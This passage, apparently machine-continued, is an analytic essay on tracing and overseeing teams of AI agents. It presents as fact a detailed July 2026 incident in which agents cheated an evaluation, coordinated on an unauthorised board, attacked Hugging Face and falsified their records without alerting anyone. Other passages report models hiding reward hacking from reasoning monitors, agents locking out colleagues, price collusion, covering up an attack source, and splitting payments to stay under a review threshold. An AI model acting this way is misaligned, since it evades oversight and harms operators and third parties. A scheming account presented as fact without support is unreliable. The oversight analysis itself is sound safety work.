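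But nobody enforces the lead's own duty to test the program, so the arrangement depends on the model's willingness to do what its role requires. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) provides some evidence that models will obey without the threat of a penalty. In the study, teams wrote reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager who could send work back and once with one who could only comment. Workers nearly always revised when ordered to, although they would have faced no penalty for ignoring the order.

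The typical second draft kept 88% of the first and added words such as "may" and "could". Five AI judges rated the final reports slightly less useful than those from teams whose manager could only comment. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have the power to send work back only when it can verify something. Their experiment better supports withholding this power from managers that can't verify anything than granting it to those that can, because 85 of the 86 reports already had every technical specification right and left the manager nothing to correct.

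The sepsis lead fits their rule because it can run the program on labelled records and count the missed cases. The ethics lead in the consulting teams had no such test but still raised scores with Opus 4.1, so authority can sometimes help without firm verification. Unlike the sepsis lead, the laptop manager could only ask for changes, not make them itself.

### When the lead is wrong

A lead with access to every file can also break working code or declare an unsafe program safe. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams of cooperative agents, all running on the same model, so their results do not show what a faulty lead would do. A lead running on the same model as the coders may also miss the same errors they do. The transcript analysis checked only whether at least one agent had tested the program, so it does not show whether the other coders checked less once they had a lead to rely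 on.

Other experiments suggest that colleagues may not catch a lead's mistake. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of five agents that planned a patient's treatment. One agent recommended the plan that followed medical guidelines, and then another, a senior clinician with deliberately biased instructions, recommended a worse one. When the prompts for the last two agents, an auditor and a summariser, described the clinician as highly experienced, they adopted the worse plan in all ten runs, even though the same prompts warned that authorities can be wrong. Without that description, they never adopted it. Ten runs of one scenario can't show how common such deference is, but a title like "safety lead" could have a similar effect.

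Adding a supervisor above the lead may not help much. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents as conference area chairs, who recommend whether to accept a paper, and program chairs, who make the final decision. In the hardest cases, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review argued for it. The final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time, or 28% when the prompts spelled out the chairs' duties. The program chair had the paper and all the reviews but agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when told to decide independently, it agreed in 891 of 939. The real decision may sometimes have been wrong, but such consistent agreement means that the program chair did very little independent checking.

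In the same study, agents acting as judges repeated a planted false statement in only 2.9% of rulings when they could check it against the court record. Leads may also be dependable on questions they can look up, but less so on matters of judgement. An operator could therefore take the measurable part of the decision away from the lead and have a separate program block the release of any sepsis classifier that misses too many cases in a test set. Like the gate at the train station, this one would work even if the lead made a mistake. It would catch only the failures it measures, and the operator would have to choose the threshold. A person should make that choice anyway, because the safety goal and the budget cannot both be met, and the lead should report that conflict instead of settling it alone.

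## Reading interaction traces from a coding team and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

An operator who appoints a safety lead needs the interaction trace to find out whether the lead tested anything, and a record of the assignment to compare the trace with. The finished program isn't enough evidence, because a careless team can produce a good program by luck, and the list of roles shows only what the operator intended.

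### Comparing a team with its assignment

*OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding teams built around this comparison. Before a run, a researcher writes a file that lists the roles, their instructions, tools and token limits, and which roles may message each other. The record of every run opens with this assignment, so it includes teammates that never act, which a log of actions alone would omit. Of the ten other agent tools that Hsu and colleagues examined, seven recorded only part of the assignment, for example by omitting agents that never started.

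During the run, OpenCollab blocks any tool call outside the agent's role and any message to another agent that the assignment doesn't allow. It also estimates how many tokens each model call will use and blocks the call if it would exceed the agent's token allowance. It records the blocked actions in the same numbered event log as the agents' model calls, tool calls and file changes. It also logs why each agent stopped, so a reader can tell whether the agent finished or ran out of tokens.

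Afterwards, a program compares the log with the assignment on six points: participation, delegation, role boundaries, budgets, the flow of information, and how the system shortened long conversations. It rates each point adherent, deviant or unverifiable, and a run counts as adherent only if all six points do. In the experiments, OpenCollab enforced the last four, so only participation and delegation could vary. In practice, the program therefore measured whether every teammate had done any work.

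Hsu and colleagues ran several versions of a three-agent team on 36 software problems. An agent called the adopter received each problem, could ask two coders for help, and submitted the final code. All agents ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, except in the last row of the table.

| Version | Runs in which both coders worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | | 25 |
| Adopter free to choose | 17 | 27 |
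| Adopter free to choose, and told its budget | 27 | 25 |
| Adopter told to delegate | 33 | 26 |
| Adopter able only to read files and accept a coder's work | 34 | 19 |
| Adopter free to choose, all agents on GPT-5.6-Luna | 35 | 22 |

When the adopter was free to choose, it left out at least one coder in 14 runs. Another five runs could not be classified from the log because they were cut off after the adopter had begun to delegate. The third row used the same budget as the second and differed only in two added sentences, which told the adopter how many tokens it had and how many an agent working alone typically used. On a larger set of 72 problems, the same two sentences raised the share of adherent runs from 54% to 81%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

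The adopter that could only read files followed the assignment almost every time, yet its team solved fewer problems than an agent working alone. Adherence therefore shows whether the team under test worked as assigned, not how well it performed.

A clean verdict on role boundaries also doesn't prove that an agent kept to its role. In one version, the adopter lost its file-editing tools but kept the command line, which can also change files. The log would show such a change as a permitted tool call, so the verdict would still be clean. A reader would have to check the commands and file changes to find out whether the adopter had done the coders' job.

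### An attempt, a refusal and a changed plan

The following trace is invented. In it, the billing team works under rules that let the reviewer read files and send messages but not edit anything. "Latest input" is the most recent entry the agent had received when it acted.

| Entry | Time | Agent | Event | Latest input | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | Planner | Asks the executor to fix the rounding of refunds | User's request | Version 3 |
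| 2 | 14:07 | Executor | Edits the invoice file and asks for a review | 1 | Version 3 |
| 3 | 14:09 | Reviewer | Attempts to edit the invoice file | 2 | Version 3 |
| 4 | 14:09 | System | Refuses the edit, since the reviewer may only read | 3 | Version 3 |
| 5 | 14:10 | Reviewer | Tells the executor which line is wrong | 4 | Version 3 |
| 6 | 14:14 | Executor | Corrects the line | 5 | Version 3 |

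In entries 3 to 5, the reviewer tried to do the executor's job and then went back to its own. One attempt is not role drift, but a rising number of refusals would be a sign of it.

The trace does not show that the refusal caused the message in entry 5. The reviewer may have planned to write to the executor anyway, after making the edit.

In one OpenCollab run, the submitted code failed tests that required a particular name the problem description never mentioned. Hsu and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure did not follow from the missing delegation, though a reader of the trace could easily blame it. The adopter briefed both coders after about 13 minutes, but then wrote the code itself instead of waiting. At minute 27 it wrote that it would wait for their replies, and then made five more model calls. It ran out of tokens at minute 33. The coders started only after that, and one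 of them reported its finished work to an adopter that had already stopped.

### Recording the rules and linking the agents

The last column of the invented trace serves the same purpose as the digest of the rulebook in the simulated market's log. Without it, if the operator later gave the reviewer editing rights, anyone reading the trace after that would wrongly conclude that the system had refused a permitted edit. Augé, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Lab*, observe that developers usually bury budgets and permissions in code or configure them elsewhere, where nobody can compare them with what the agents did.

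MAS-Lab, a system for building and testing teams of agents, keeps such rules in separate, versioned files. A file can limit the number of tool calls or restrict which agents may delegate to which. The system applies the rules as each action happens and records its decision in the same ordered stream as the agents' tool calls, model requests and delegations. In the main example, a moderator plans trips with three specialists who handle schedules, routes and fares. The same team can run with or without a file that enforces a budget. If the fares agent looks up only two prices, a reader needs to know whether a limit of two was in force before judging the agent careless.

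A trace of several agents also has to show what each agent had received. OpenCollab let only one agent run at a time, so a numbered list gave the true order of events. When agents run in parallel, timestamps are a poor guide to what each one knew. Suppose the schedule agent reports a cancelled train at 10:03 and the route agent recommends that train at 10:04. If the route agent had already received the report, it ignored a warning. If the report was still waiting for delivery, the route agent did nothing wrong and the operator should fix the messaging. The timestamps are the same in either case, so the trace needs to link the report to the moment the route agent received it.

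MAS-Lab requires the designer to declare a name for every agent, tool and permitted delegation, so that a reader can attribute each event. It can also export its records through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard in which an event can include the ID of the event that triggered it.

### The records from July 2026

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct many of these links afterwards. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Because of an oversight in the test, many had impossible tasks. Some of these agents found one another, set up an unauthorised message board, and worked together to cheat. The attack grew out of their search for information about how the test was scored. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately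 switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the traces. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based mainly on two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments, that together made up over 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

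OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test its coverage, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, looked in the set for the action that had written each one, and found it for 93. They estimate that the final set captures a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

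The investigators used the fuller records to correct some of their earlier conclusions. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main coordinators.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as the date on a web response, and estimated the times in between. To check this method, they hid known times and predicted them from neighbouring ones. Half of about 139,000 predictions were within roughly 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day a project began, but not always which of two agents had an idea first.

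### Sorting about 1,200 agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The first number comes mainly from a text search, since any agent that used the board left a recognisable string in its transcript. The second required judging what each agent was doing, and the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, were far too long for three people to read.

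The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in 12 "sweeps". Each sweep covered every part of every transcript and addressed one question, such as whether the agent was attacking Hugging Face, helping others, or trying to warn people. For each part, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the findings. People checked only some of the results.

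These checks found that one analysis agent had overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another had described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. It was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Anderson recommends always using a different model for the monitor than for the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family.

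The figure of 700 is therefore an estimate. It is about 58% of all the agents that used the board, but some of those had stopped before the attack began. Of 533 agents established on the board by then, more than 90% joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

### Conventions on the message board

The agents soon developed rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to manage shared files and equipment, and named an "owner" for some tasks. Pattern matching found about 3,800 such coordination messages.

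In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared location. When B's file disappeared and B did not answer, agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled that in a similar emergency, another agent had waited for a set time and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto, and uploaded the copy. B later thanked D for taking over. Other agents followed this kind of procedure only nominally. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived.

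The transcripts sometimes show whether an agent copied an idea or came up with it independently. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. On 10 July another agent found the main list too crowded and created an inbox, apparently without knowing about the first. Several more inboxes followed. In the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found, an agent inspected a colleague's inbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and made its own. To someone who saw only the board, all of these inboxes would look like a single idea spreading.

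Another convention, signing messages, began after an agent admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Within hours, agents were signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could verify the sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

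Anagnou and Salge would count these conventions as norms only if the agents maintained them by rewarding or punishing one another. Agents complained about colleagues who ignored a HOLD and pressured those who hesitated to keep a promise. But the investigators do not describe regular punishment, so the evidence that the conventions were norms in this strict sense is incomplete.

### Doubts and the failure to alert anyone

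Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the action was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided the most disruptive actions but carried on with the rest.

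The agents' clearest example of restraint came from applying the board's own rules. An agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the others to approve or veto it. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first seems to have obeyed. The agents enforced a limit on one another during an activity that broke their operator's rules.

No agent in the transcripts alerted a person. The sweep for this behaviour found ten possible cases of an agent considering it, but only three to six were real on inspection. According to an analysis agent, some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

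This finding is stronger than a mere lack of reports because the investigators searched nearly all the relevant transcripts for attempts, although the missing portion could still contain one. There is less evidence on whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for such doubts, so there is no reliable figure for how common they were.

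### Missing and false entries

The traces show what an agent posted, roughly when, and which agents responded. The order of events can also rule out explanations. For example, activity fell sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face didn't shut out the remaining agents until 13 July, so that can't explain the earlier fall. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was.

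Some events are missing altogether. The copy of the board does not include messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. Resetting an agent's working environment erased part of the transcript, and other transcripts seem to end too early. An agent whose memory had gone back to an earlier state could later find messages it had sent that were no longer in its memory.

Other entries are false. Because the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, some tested ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained successful falsifications. The falsifications that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. An early search for deception missed this activity entirely. An append-only log would not have solved the problem, since it doesn't guarantee that entries are true when they are written.

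Motives are even harder to infer from the traces. The investigators had an AI agent tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several tags per agent. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail. Even if the tags are right, they describe only what the agents wrote. An agent can imitate others without saying so, and some kinds of training make written reasoning less informative.

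### Comparison runs and replays

The board may have led agents to join the attack, or it may have brought together agents that were already willing. More than 90% of the established agents joined, typically after reading about the attack, which is consistent with the board having influenced them. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Comparing these agents with the thousands that never found the board would not show which explanation is right, because the two groups probably differed before any contact.

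OpenCollab's results show how misleading a plausible causal story can be. When the adopter was free to choose, the team solved 27 problems and a single agent solved 25, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Both coders worked in only 47.2% of the runs. If the team setup helped only in those runs, its effect there would be 5.6 / 0.472, or about 11.8 points. Because the single agent had attempted the same problems, Hsu and colleagues could check:

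| Team's runs | Number | Team's result compared with the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders worked | 17 | 1 problem fewer |
| Not adherent, or unverifiable | 19 | 3 problems more |

The whole advantage came from runs in which the planned collaboration did not fully take place. It may also be noise, since the outcome changed on five of the 36 problems when Hsu and colleagues reran the single agent without changing anything.

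Looking only at the collaborative runs could also lead a reader to conclude wrongly that teamwork causes failure. Hsu and colleagues argue that agents solve easy problems alone and ask for help when they are stuck, so the runs with the most teamwork contain more hard problems. Running a single agent on every problem guards against this error, because each team result can be compared with a single agent's result on the same problem.

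A replay can test the effect of a single decision. In the billing example, the operator could restore the team to the moment just after the reviewer's attempted edit and run it forward 40 times, refusing the edit in 20 runs and allowing it in the other 20. If the reviewer writes to the executor in 18 of the runs with a refusal and in 4 of the runs without one, the refusal very probably caused most of the messages that followed it. The repetitions are necessary because a language model can choose differently from the same starting point. The operator must also have saved the files, the conversation, the rules and the exact version of the model. Augé and colleagues include replay in MAS-Lab, and the tools in their trip planner always return the same answer to the same question, which removes one source of variation.

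Researchers could replay the July incident from the moment before the agents first read the board and hide it from half of them. That would test the board's effect on agents that were already searching for a way to cheat. To test whether the group achieved more than its members could have alone, researchers would need to run whole new groups in a secure environment, some with a shared channel and some without. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones together that even long-running individual agents probably could not have reached, but they acknowledge this is hard to know without further experiments. Anderson cites a comparison by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that used the same number of tokens, though Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks.

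Either experiment would need the model that most of the attacking agents ran on. OpenAI has encrypted that model and closed it to research, so nobody can currently run the comparison for those agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but only about one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on it, and it may respond differently to the same messages.

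## Benefits and costs of transparency in teams of AI agents

The July 2026 traces let investigators reconstruct an attack after it had happened. An operator who hopes that visible traces will also prevent harm relies on four premises:

1. The behaviour that matters appears in the trace.
2. The trace is accurate.
3. Someone reads it in time.
4. The reader can act on it.

The operator can stop a violation only if all four conditions hold for it. If each held for 90% of violations, independently of the others, the operator could stop about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

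This argument is about operators, but agents may also see the trace, including the one whose conduct it records. For example, the billing team's reviewer could read the entry about its refused edit and learn the rule, or learn only which edits the system detects.

### Behaviour that leaves no words

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, models used to need written working to solve hard problems. According to AISI figures in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for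 earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model might also plan a violation without the plan appearing in its trace.

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

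Logs record an agent's actions whether or not the agent writes about them. If the executor deletes a customer table, the log contains the command. Agents in a team also have to write down anything they want a colleague to know. These records are weaker evidence of violations made up of innocent-looking actions, such as two sellers matching each other's prices week after week.

A complete log can also reveal what agents failed to do. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each had private documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The messages alone could not have shown this, because an agent may check a claim without mentioning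 it.

### Accurate records and misleading explanations

A log entry written by the system is better evidence than an agent's account of what it did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

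Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further figure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start of training:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
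| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have detected about 10% fewer shortcuts while the model was taking 26% more. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

The exact figures may not hold for other models, because they come from one model in one small training run that did not feed into any production model. But reasoning can become misleading in other ways too. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models with a penalty for moving too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks while their reasoning described solving them honestly.

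Google's result implies that penalising the content of a reasoning trace can stop a model from admitting misconduct without stopping the misconduct. The risk is greatest in training, which changes the model. A run-time fine changes only the model's input, so it may have less effect, but it creates the same incentive. If the executor writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, the operator should fine it for skipping the tests, not for disclosing the plan. The operator can still use the reasoning to decide which actions to inspect.

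An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, nevertheless raises the possibility that rewarding good reasoning step by step is the right approach, even if it makes models harder to monitor. Google's accident doesn't rule this out, because the penalty involved wasn't designed to improve reasoning. Developers who try this approach will need to measure a model's conduct without relying on what it writes.

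Checking agents' explanations against independent records is the best way to defend the premise that they are accurate. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its team leader found no approval on record. Other agents said documents were "not provided" when colleagues they had never contacted had them. The researchers point out that an outsider cannot tell such a mistake from deception without logs of what each agent did. Those logs need to be complete, because a gap can make an honest agent appear to have invented something. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main evidence and no other record exists. For such reasons, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading models' reasoning only alongside other safety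 methods.

### Reading in time

Suppose a team of ten agents writes 2 million tokens a day, or about 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) warned that reading by hand was unlikely to scale, and operators now commonly use AI monitors instead. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use them.

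An AI monitor reduces how much people have to read, but it produces alerts that they have to check. Suppose it checks 10,000 actions a day, of which five are violations. It catches four of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. A person then has about 104 alerts to examine, of which about 100 are false. At five minutes each, this takes almost nine hours. Recording more actions of the same kind would produce more alerts, so reducing the rate of false alarms may help this operator more than keeping a fuller record.

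Storage is a smaller problem. Two million tokens of text a day take up about 8 megabytes, or 3 gigabytes a year. Replays need more space because they require copies of the agents' working environment. Saving a 5-gigabyte copy after each of 500 daily actions would take 2.5 terabytes a day, unless the system stored only the changes.

How soon someone must read agents' logs depends on how fast the damage happens. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. To get their own jobs through, they wrote programs that polled the system up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. An automatic limit on requests could have prevented this failure. Someone reading the log the next morning could only explain it, but the explanation would help the operator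 decide where to set the limit. Late reading is therefore useful when a problem is likely to recur, but it doesn't help with the first irreversible mistake.

### A reader with the power to act

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. Without either, detection may change nothing. In one software team that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped it anyway. The warning was only a message, but it would have stopped the package if the release tool had required the security agent's approval.

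Giving every reader the power to act is a poor solution, though. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a colleague's.

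These agents could see what the others did but not what they had been told to do. In many runs, the agents eventually explained their goals and agreed on a truce, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended this way. But the most capable models often locked the others out before that. Agents that can see one another's actions should therefore also see one another's assignments, and only agents whose role includes enforcement should be able to lock another agent out.

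### Attribution and appeal

A trace can show which agent took an action, but it may not settle who is responsible for the result. Suppose a supervisor sets a tight deadline, a planner leaves out a testing step, and an executor ships faulty code. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four requirements for dividing up responsibility in such cases: only those who contributed to an outcome bear responsibility, nobody bears more than they could foresee, someone always bears a meaningful share, and the shares add up to the whole. They prove that, in their model, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet all four once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold and people and agents influence one another in a loop.

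Suppose, to simplify, that the supervisor and the planner could each foresee 30% of the risk and the executor 20%. Their shares of the blame then add up to at most 80%, and nobody bears the rest. A more detailed log doesn't help, because the limit comes from what each of them could predict. This is a problem for a court that must divide up damages, but less of one for an operator, who can make the repository require tests without deciding who is to blame.

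Agents may also correct themselves if they expect someone to check their actions. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model told not to use code for a calculation considered doing so anyway because nobody would know, then realised that its tool calls were visible and decided to comply. In another example, a model given an impossible coding task speculated about whether hidden tests would catch what it was doing. Visibility can thus deter an agent but also give it a reason to look for ways to act unobserved, though these two excerpts don't show how often either happens.

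A monitored agent can also use its trace to contest a sanction. Suppose a monitor fines a retriever for inventing a quotation because the log shows no visit to the web page, but the retriever had fetched the page with a command-line script that the monitor did not recognise. The retriever can point to the script if the notice identifies the rule, the quotation and the missing visit, but can do little more than deny the charge if the notice mentions only "fabrication". Someone still has to check the retriever's answer against the log, since the answer may be false.

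### Learning from other agents' mistakes

In theory, public sanctions let agents learn a norm without breaking it themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* with 50 norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. They chose arbitrary norms so that a model could not simply recall the right behaviour from its training.

In each test, a newcomer joined between five and nine scripted agents in a simulated café, shop or similar place. It could see everyone's moves, and a red cross marked any agent that had just broken the hidden norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to apply its final belief about the norm in new situations. It succeeded only if it completed its task without any violations.

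The best model, Claude Opus 5, had a success rate of 55.3%, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% when violations did not count, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%.

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Li and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn from others, which fits the result for compliance but slightly overstates the result for violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without any penalty, and gave it up only when it was penalized itself.

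The design may have contributed to the difference. The newcomer's prompt kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so most of the compliant moves soon dropped out of the prompt. Still, the 173 moves were spread over 56 steps, so about 30 would have been visible at any time. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

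Norms may be even harder to infer in real teams, because sanctions can come late or in private and the norms can change. Operators should therefore publish the norm itself rather than rely on agents to infer it from a list of penalties. Publishing the penalties may still help people check that the operator applies the norm evenly.

### Conformity and misplaced trust

Agents that can see one another's work may copy it, but they can also behave alike without copying. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". They probably chose the name independently because they had the same model and instructions. Hiding their work from one another would not have prevented this, but a shared list of names already in use might have. Anthropic suggests a common forum as one possible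 remedy.

Discussion can produce a different kind of conformity. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of cases, while groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

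The agents in this experiment saw too few of one another's facts and perhaps too many of one another's early opinions. Each agent could instead post its facts in a shared file before any of them states a preference. Anthropic did not test this, but it fits the earlier finding that simulated agents curated a knowledge base more accurately when they could not see one another's votes.

More information helps only if agents can tell which of it to trust. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so comparing them could reveal which scout was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

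It would be better to let agents see where a claim came from and how reliable its source has been than to make them more suspicious in general. This gives them a reason to doubt one colleague without doubting all of them. General suspicion would not solve both problems, because an agent that distrusts everyone may resist the lying scout but may also ignore the one colleague who knows something decisive about a candidate.

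### Confidential data and withheld information

The study of teams with private documents also found several drawbacks to privacy. In one legal task, an agent wrote in its report that an expert's report and a spreadsheet had not been provided, although colleagues it had not contacted had both. Agents could consult a directory of colleagues but often didn't. They contacted colleagues much more readily when the task description named the missing document and its holder. Operators can therefore avoid much of this problem by telling agents who holds which documents, without giving everyone access to them.

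In 73 of 175 valid agreements from contract negotiations, at least one side could have done better without making the other worse off. Both sides kept their prices and priorities private. The figures don't separate the effect of this secrecy from that of poor bargaining.

Sharing more would have caused problems too. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their spending policies to sellers, who could use them to charge more. Other agents sent whole files when a single fact would have been enough, and one such file contained private keys. In another case, a vendor and a client agreed on a $24,000 settlement for a service failure. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

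An agent may withhold information when its role calls for it, as when a negotiator hides the highest price its client will pay. A compliance agent that hides evidence is failing at its job. In some of the security scenarios, an agent had private instructions to cover up the source of an attack, and it named a decoy even after a colleague had sent it proof of the real source. These cases show that a reader needs to know an agent's role and instructions before calling its silence a violation. They don't show how often such failures happen, because Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and set out only to find which failures occur.

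### Published limits and market data

Publishing a norm helps agents comply with it, but publishing the exact threshold that triggers a monitor may help them evade it. Suppose a company has a person review every payment above $10,000. An agent that wants to pay a supplier $18,000 without review can make two payments of $9,000. The company can close this gap by applying the limit to each supplier's daily total. It can also check some smaller payments at random, keep the selection secret, and fine any agent it catches splitting a payment. This approach works only on agents that respond to fines, but the company can still publish the rule.

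Shared data can also help competitors coordinate. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched prices to the penny even without a direct channel, by using a public board of listings.

Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. The test is whether prices stay above the competitive level, but Anthropic does not report the price level. Collusion is also not inevitable, since no model in the market scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues colluded unless its prompt encouraged it to.

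A market cannot simply hide its prices from sellers' agents, since buyers need them and a seller's agent can look at the same page as a buyer. Information that buyers don't need, such as each rival's stock, output or planned discounts, is easier to restrict. In the simulated market with public rules, by contrast, both firms saw the full market history, and the enforcement system used the same data to detect violations.

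### Four levels of access

An operator can choose how much of a trace each reader sees and when. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes monitoring agents during operation from investigating incidents afterwards, and the two tasks need different access to the trace.

| Access | What the reader sees | A suitable team | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every entry as it happens | Agents that maintain a customer database | High reading costs, and many secrets in one place |
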